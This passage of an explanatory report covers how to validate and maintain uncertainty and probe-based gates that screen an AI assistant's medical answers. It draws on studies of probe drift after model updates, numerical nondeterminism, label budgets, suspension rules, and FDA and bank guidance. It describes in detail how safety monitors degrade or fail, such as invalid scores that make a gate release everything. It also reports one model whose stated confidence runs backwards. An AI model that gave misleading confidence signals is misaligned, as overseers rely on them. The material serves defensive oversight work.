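The updated model's activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. When Duan retrained probes on the updated model, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair takes less work and needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through both models, fits a map A that converts the new activations x′ into approximations of the old ones, and gives the old probe Ax′ in place of x′. In Duan's test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it.

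Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, so its results don't show whether the old threshold still works. Shire and Kim tested the repair without changing the threshold. With one way of fitting the map, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and with another it did so in 13. An operator who uses this repair should reset the threshold afterwards.

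Nobody has explained why Duan's probes lost so much more than Shire and Kim's. The studies used different models, training data and properties, and Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt while Shire and Kim's averaged over tokens. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning a small Qwen model lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 0.08 to 0.10. The drop was less than 0.05 for probes that represent an activation by its angles to a shared set of reference points.

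In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) applied probes from base models to versions of those models trained to imitate a stronger model. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts turned by 30 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by at most 0.011. The size of the angle didn't predict the change in AUROC, so an operator can't use the angle to decide whether to retest a probe.

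### Differences between runs of the same model

The numbers a model computes also change slightly when nobody has updated it. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested sentiment and spam probes on three models, using the same texts under different batch sizes and numerical formats.

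The probes' verdicts differed between two runs in 0.076% of cases when the probes read the prompt, and in 2.8% when they read the twentieth token of the model's answer. Most of the changes at the twentieth token occurred because rounding had led the model to choose a different word, after which the two answers diverged. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and in 0.15% where it had stayed the same.

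Accuracy at the twentieth token moved by only 0.31 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The clinic's error rates would therefore stay about the same, but a patient who asked the same question twice might have one answer released and the other withheld. Safety probes may be less stable, since they often use strict thresholds on harder cases.

Khatri also found a more serious fault. In one numerical format, the activations of Gemma-3-4B grew too large to represent, and the computer stored "not a number" in their place. In most programming languages, checking whether such a value exceeds a threshold returns false, so a gate that blocks scores above the threshold would release everything. A gate should withhold any output whose score is missing or invalid.

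A supplier may update a hosted model without announcing it. Because prompt scores are stable, an operator can check for this by scoring the same stored prompts every day. A shift much larger than rounding can produce is a sign that the model has changed.

### The routine after an update

The clinic has more work to do than an operator who checks prompts, because its gate judges answers. The new version will write new answers, so the old labels no longer apply. The clinic also can't assume that a more accurate version will still get right everything the old one did. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that identify answers an update has changed from right to wrong. Among multiple-choice questions that the old version had got right, the new version's confidence identified these errors with an AUROC of 0.82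 to 0.85. But an operator rarely knows which questions the old version got right, and over all questions the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.63. No signal was best for every task and update.

The clinic should therefore keep its stored questions together with reference answers written by physicians, which make new answers quicker to grade. For each update, it should:

1. Run the stored questions through the new version, with the instructions and settings that patients will get, and grade the answers.
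2. Measure AUROC, the detection rate and the false-positive rate at the old threshold, to see whether the signal has weakened or only the threshold has moved.
3. Set a new threshold and certify it with the exact binomial bound.
4. Record the model version, the calibration examples, the threshold, the expected base rate, the permitted false-positive rate and the date.
5. Once patients use the new version, label a random sample of released answers and another of flagged ones.

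The record in step 4 follows *X-LocVul* (2026), a study of tools that find security flaws in code, which recommends storing these details with the model.

The clinic needs both samples in step 5 because calculating the detection rate requires the number of wrong answers the gate flagged and the number it released.

### How many labels a monthly check needs

Suppose the clinic wants to notice if its selective risk doubles from 2.6% to 5.2%. The calculation assumes that the clinic picks released answers at random, that the physicians' labels are correct, that errors are independent, and that the risk stays constant over the month. The clinic also accepts at most a 5% chance of a false alarm each month. The binomial distribution then gives:

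| Released answers labelled | Alarm if at least this many are wrong | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4.5% | 41% |
| 250 | 12 | 3.0% | 64% |
| 500 | 20 | 3.8% | 90% |

The clinic therefore needs about 500 labels a month. It would need more if errors were rarer, because the sample must contain enough of them. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% takes about 1,300 labels, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 13,000.

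If selective risk doubles, about 200 more wrong answers reach patients every day, or 6,000 in a month. The clinic could find the problem after about 1,000 of these extra wrong answers by labelling the 500 answers in the first five days after an update. It would still need the monthly check, because patients' questions can change even when the model does not.

### Deciding in advance what suspends the gate

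The clinic should write its suspension rules before it sees any results, when nobody has a reason to explain a bad month away. They might look like this:

| Event | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or its settings change | Suspends the gate until it has certified a new threshold |
| An answer's score is missing or not a number | Withholds that answer |
| The share of answers flagged in a day leaves the range 20% to 25% | Labels 500 released answers at once |
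| At least 20 of 500 released answers are wrong | Suspends the gate and labels another 500 |

The third rule adds no work until it applies, because checking it requires no labels. The gate normally flags 22.4% of answers, and with 10,000 answers a day, chance alone would almost never move that rate outside the rule's range. The last rule includes a second sample because false alarms add up. With a 3.8% chance of a false alarm each month, the clinic has about a 37% chance of at least one in a year.

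The clinic must not release every answer by default when it suspends the gate. It can instead have the nurse check every answer, which by the earlier figures costs $142,500 a day, compared with $112,000 for withholding flagged answers while the gate works properly. If the gate still wrongly withholds 1,440 right answers a day, at a cost of $72,000, nurse checks become cheaper once the gate lets through more than about 350 wrong answers a day. That is a selective risk of about 4.5%, so an alarm at 20 errors in 500, or 4%, is set at about the right level. If the nurse couldn't check that many answers and the clinic could only release them all, the gate would be worth keeping until it let through 640 wrong answers a day.

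## How much evidence each use requires

Labelling answers, certifying a threshold and rechecking it every month takes a lot of work, which some uses of a signal, such as ranking drafts for a doctor, don't justify. Drug regulators and bank supervisors already have standards that match the evidence required to the use.

### Biomarkers in drug development

A biomarker is a measurement, such as blood pressure or the level of a protein, that serves as a sign of health, disease or the effect of a treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, keep a joint glossary of terms for judging biomarkers. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), last updated in November 2021, distinguishes:

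- *analytical validation*, which shows that a test measures accurately and repeatably, but not that the measurement is useful
- *clinical validation*, which shows that the measurement identifies or predicts what it is supposed to
- *context of use*, a statement of how people will use the measurement and for what purpose

For an entropy gate, clinical validation means testing whether entropy predicts wrong answers, and the context of use is the clinic's statement of use. The gate also needs analytical validation, even though software seems exact, because computed values can be invalid or vary between runs. Khatri found that one numerical format turned a model's activations into "not a number", and an anaesthesia monitor gave different values when researchers replayed the same recording.

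Since 2016, US law has let the FDA *qualify* a biomarker, so that any company may rely on it within one stated context of use. The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification* (2018) recommends that developers describe the harm that would follow if the biomarker's correlation with the outcome proved misleading. A biomarker for side effects could miss early damage and endanger trial participants, or raise a false alarm and stop a good drug. The agency suggests using such a biomarker alongside existing safety checks. It also suggests starting with a limited use. For example, developers might first use a biomarker to choose doses and later, with more data, to judge whether a drug works.

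Under this scheme, the FDA expects some knowledge of mechanism. When a biomarker combines several measurements with different weights, the agency wants a biological reason for the weights. BioCentury's *FNIH releases final biomarker framework* (2016) reports that the 2016 framework that preceded the draft also included expectations about knowledge of molecular mechanisms. A linear probe would be hard to justify this way, because it combines thousands of activations using weights learned in training, and nobody could give a reason for each one. The FDA still marks the 2018 document as a draft that is not for implementation, so these expectations are only recommendations.

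### The FDA's draft on AI credibility

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company defines the question and the context of use, rates the risk, then plans, carries out and documents its tests, and decides whether the model is adequate. The risk rating depends on *model influence*, which is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how bad a wrong decision would be.

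The FDA gives two invented examples. In the first, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. A company wants an AI model to pick low-risk participants who can go home. The model alone would decide, and a mistake could kill someone, so the model's influence, the consequence of a wrong decision and the overall risk are all high. In the second, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of Drug B. A wrong volume is also serious, but staff measure a sample of vials from each batch before releasing it, so the model's influence is low and its overall risk is medium.

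When the clinic's gate releases answers alone, it is like Drug A's model. If a nurse checks the flagged answers, the gate still has high influence over the wrong answers it releases, because the nurse never sees them. Drug B's case is different because the factory's sample can reveal a fault that the camera missed. A monthly sample of the clinic's released answers doesn't reduce the gate's influence, because patients have already read them.

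The FDA acknowledges that people may find it hard to understand how an AI model reaches its conclusions, so it asks companies to describe how they built and tested the model, including its inputs, structure and training data. Companies should test the model on independent data, for example from a different trial or health system, and give confidence intervals for every performance figure. When the risk is higher, the performance criteria should be stricter and companies should provide more detail. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.

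This part of the scheme began as an engineering standard for models based on known physical equations. The FDA borrowed the steps for defining the question, the use and the risk, and these work equally well without a theory. But independent test data can't fully replace a theory, because they show only how the model performs under the conditions the data came from.

The FDA still calls the guidance a draft in *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page that lists publications up to January 2026. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that the agency's drug centre has since added new AI guidance to its agenda. None of this guidance would cover an assistant that answers patients' questions. If such an assistant counts as a medical device, other rules apply, and those are also unsettled. Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback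 on generative AI regulations*, describes a discussion paper on the subject that the agency published in August.

### Bank guidance on model risk

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices.

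The guidance ties the amount of checking to a model's *materiality*, which depends on how much business the model affects and how important its purpose is. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for changes. It needs to validate a more material model more closely by judging whether the design is sound, comparing outputs with what actually happened, and monitoring the model in use. The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed.

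Banks can validate a model without a theory of how it works. Their regulators accept that examining the theory is sometimes less practical than using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. This approach is more lenient than the biomarker scheme. An operator should be careful about adopting it, because interpretability software can be wrong and two models can make the same mistakes.

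The guidance also excludes generative AI and agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly, so it doesn't cover a bank's chat assistant. A bank could reasonably treat a probe that reads the assistant's activations as covered, because the probe is a small classifier that generates nothing, but the guidance doesn't settle this. Neither the regulators nor the FDA give operators figures to copy, such as a number of labels or a maximum error rate.

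### A validity screen from personality testing

Researchers have begun to develop tests for language models' confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, borrowed a method from personality questionnaires, which often include validity scales to check whether a person's answers are worth interpreting. One such scale identifies people who claim virtues that almost nobody has.

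Cacioli gave 524 questions to each of 20 models from seven families. After answering, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. Three of the screen's indices match familiar quantities if we treat a withdrawal as a flag:

L = share of wrong answers kept = 1 − detection rate

Fp = share of right answers withdrawn = false-positive rate

RBS = Fp − share of wrong answers withdrawn = false-positive rate − detection rate

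(Cacioli describes L in one place as the share of all answers kept, but the published values fit the definition above.) The screen rated 14 models Valid, three Indeterminate and three Invalid. The table below shows rates for the Invalid models, calculated from Cacioli's counts, with the invented clinic's gate in the last row for comparison.

| Model or gate | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
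|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.8% | 94.6% | 0.031 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3% | 3.4% | 0.522 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.518 |
| The clinic's entropy gate | 80% | 16% | 0.82 |

Gemini and Qwen kept almost all their answers, so their choices revealed little about which answers were right. DeepSeek-R1 mostly withdrew right answers and kept wrong ones. It answered 85.3% of all questions correctly, but only 11.3% of the tenth where it expressed the most confidence. Reversing its choices would give an AUROC of 0.969, far above the best Valid model's 0.717. It may have swapped the two labels, though Cacioli did not test this.

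The average AUROC was 0.624 for Valid models, 0.554 for Indeterminate ones and 0.357 for Invalid ones. Without DeepSeek-R1, the Invalid average was 0.520. When Cacioli kept only the 70% of answers with the highest confidence, accuracy rose by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Valid models and fell by 0.8 for Invalid ones. Cacioli also split the questions in half at random 1,000 times, screening the models on one half and measuring AUROC on the other, and the Valid group had the higher AUROC every time.

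Failing the screen is a good reason to reject a signal, but passing it is only weak evidence for it. Gemini 3 Flash was rated Valid, but its AUROC was only 0.539, and keeping only the more confident half of its answers slightly lowered its accuracy. A Valid rating also doesn't guarantee that confidence is informative on every kind of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall AUROC, but it scored 0.485 on one of the six kinds of task, slightly worse than guessing.

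Cacioli lists further limits. The study tested the screen on the same data that produced it, using only one set of questions and models that are often related. Seven models withdrew fewer than five wrong answers, too few for a stable rating, and a model with accuracy above 95% might need 1,000 questions or more to get one. The screen also measures nearly the same thing as the outcome it predicts, which is whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An operator with the labels to run the screen could calculate AUROC directly. The indices are mainly useful for showing how a signal fails, such as by keeping every answer or by reversing.

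### Uncertainty in agents that take many steps

An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching, running programs and sending messages, so one confidence score at the end may come too late. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring calibration error at checkpoints during the task, and tests this on four models in tasks of up to 50 steps.

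An operator can't tell how likely a whole task is to succeed from accurate confidence at each step alone. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, is right 90% of the time at each, and correctly reports 90% confidence. If errors are independent, all ten steps are right in 35% of tasks. If the errors all fall in the same tasks, all ten are right in 90% of tasks, and if no two errors ever fall in the same task, in none. Lin and colleagues found that errors within a task were related, so multiplying the step confidences would give the wrong probability of success.

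The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Combining all checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the tasks. Anyone who wants to gate an agent should therefore compare the signal with the step number, just as the clinic compares entropy with answer length, and report results separately for early and late steps. Lin and colleagues add that predicting failure is not enough, because the operator needs to know whether stepping in now would change the outcome. For example, if the agent has already sent a harmful message, stepping in can't recall it.

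### Evidence for the four roles

The table lists the evidence the clinic would need for each of the four roles a signal can have. Entries marked † adapt a recommendation from the FDA or the bank regulators. The others are inferences from the experiments and calculations above, because no existing standard covers these gates.

| | Order drafts for a doctor | Add a warning | Send to a stronger check | Block or release alone |
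|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Several drafts per question, to compare the signal with length | Answers with and without warnings, and a trial of how patients react† | Released and flagged answers, and the nurse's results on flagged ones† | Released and flagged answers, some from another clinic or period† |
| Shift tests | A new kind of task | Each main kind of question | Each kind of question that the gate may release | Each kind of question that the gate will receive |
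| Error bound | None | Confidence intervals for both error rates† | Upper bound on selective risk | Upper bounds on selective risk and on right answers withheld |
| Monitoring | How often doctors reject the first draft | Monthly sample of answers without warnings | Monthly samples of released and flagged answers | The same samples, with triggers for retesting set in advance† |
| Fallback | Random order | A warning on every answer | The nurse checks everything | Another source of evidence, or an end to this use† |
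| Effect of a missing explanation | Almost none, since a doctor reads every draft | More tests for confident errors, which get no warning | Only tested kinds of question may skip the nurse | Only tested kinds of question may get an answer |
| Verdict on the clinic's gate | Yes, after a test on drafts | Not yet | Yes, for routine questions | No, while a nurse is available |

The clinic can probably use entropy to rank drafts, but its existing test doesn't show this. The physicians labelled one answer per question, and entropy may have done well because hard questions produce both high entropy and errors. If entropy only tracks how hard a question is, it won't help a doctor choose between drafts answering the same question. In the *REWIND* data, entropy also separated right from wrong answers to the same question, which is encouraging. The clinic needs only a small test of its own, because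 the doctor reads every draft.

The clinic can't tell whether warnings do more good than harm until it runs a trial to see how patients react to them. The gate would put warnings on 2,240 answers a day. Nearly two thirds of those answers would be correct, so patients might learn to ignore the warnings. If they ignored half the warnings on wrong answers, they would act on 400 of those answers, plus the 200 wrong answers that carry no warning.

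The gate is suitable for deciding which answers to routine questions can skip the nurse. In the earlier breakdown, it released 6,700 routine answers a day, of which 50 were wrong. But one in seven of the answers it released about rare conditions was wrong. The nurse should check every answer about a rare condition, plus the 1,300 routine answers that the gate flags. If the nurse still catches 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, about 145 wrong answers reach patients each day, compared with 280 if the nurse checks only flagged answers. The daily cost falls from $82,000 to about $68,000, because the extra checks cost less than the errors they prevent.

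A random sample of 2,000 labelled answers would include about 1,340 released answers to routine questions, of which perhaps ten would be wrong. The clinic could say with 95% confidence that at most 1.3% of such answers are wrong, provided it had decided which questions counted as routine and which as rare before seeing the labels. The approval would cover only adults who write in English and the current version of the assistant. Portuguese questions would go to the nurse until the clinic had tested them.

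The clinic should not rely on the gate alone while it has a nurse. Withholding every flagged answer costs $112,000 a day, more than either arrangement with the nurse, and keeps 1,440 correct answers from patients. It also leaves the clinic with nothing to offer people who ask untested kinds of questions.

### When no gate meets the standard

Strict evidence requirements could leave the clinic without a gate, and every wrong answer would then reach patients. Thresholds can be hard to certify, and Kotte could do so in only 80 of 716 attempts.

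A signal that doesn't qualify for one role may still qualify for another. When a model isn't credible enough for its intended use, the FDA suggests options that include adding other evidence so that the model has less influence, testing more rigorously, adding controls, and narrowing the use. The bank guidance allows banks to use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

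The case for an uncertified gate is stronger if there is no nurse and the clinic would otherwise release every answer. Adding a gate then can't increase the number of wrong answers that reach patients, however poor the signal is, as long as the assistant gets only one try at each question. The clinic only has to show that flagging does more good than harm, which in the running example means that more than 20% of flagged answers are wrong. It needs a bound on selective risk if it wants to promise patients a certain accuracy or use the gate to replace another check.

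This argument doesn't apply to every gate. When a text detector flags a student's essay, the flag itself does the harm, so a weak detector may be worse than none.

### When a gate weakens other checks

A gate can also do harm by making people less careful. The polygraph committee found that officials treated employees as "cleared" once they passed, and Schuller and Ly warned against giving less anaesthetic because of a low reading on a monitor.

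Suppose the clinic's nurse currently checks all 10,000 answers and catches 90% of the wrong ones, so 100 a day reach patients. If the clinic installs the gate and has the nurse check only flagged answers, that number rises to 280, even though the gate works exactly as tested. Sending the nurse all questions about rare conditions as well reduces it to 145, still more than before. The clinic may accept this because checking everything costs $142,500 a day, but it should record the extra errors as a drawback of the gate.

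The nurse may also start reading unflagged answers less carefully without being told to. The FDA's advice to test people and models together applies here. Before reducing any checks, the clinic can give two groups of nurses the same answers, with flags for only one group, and count how many wrong answers each group approves.
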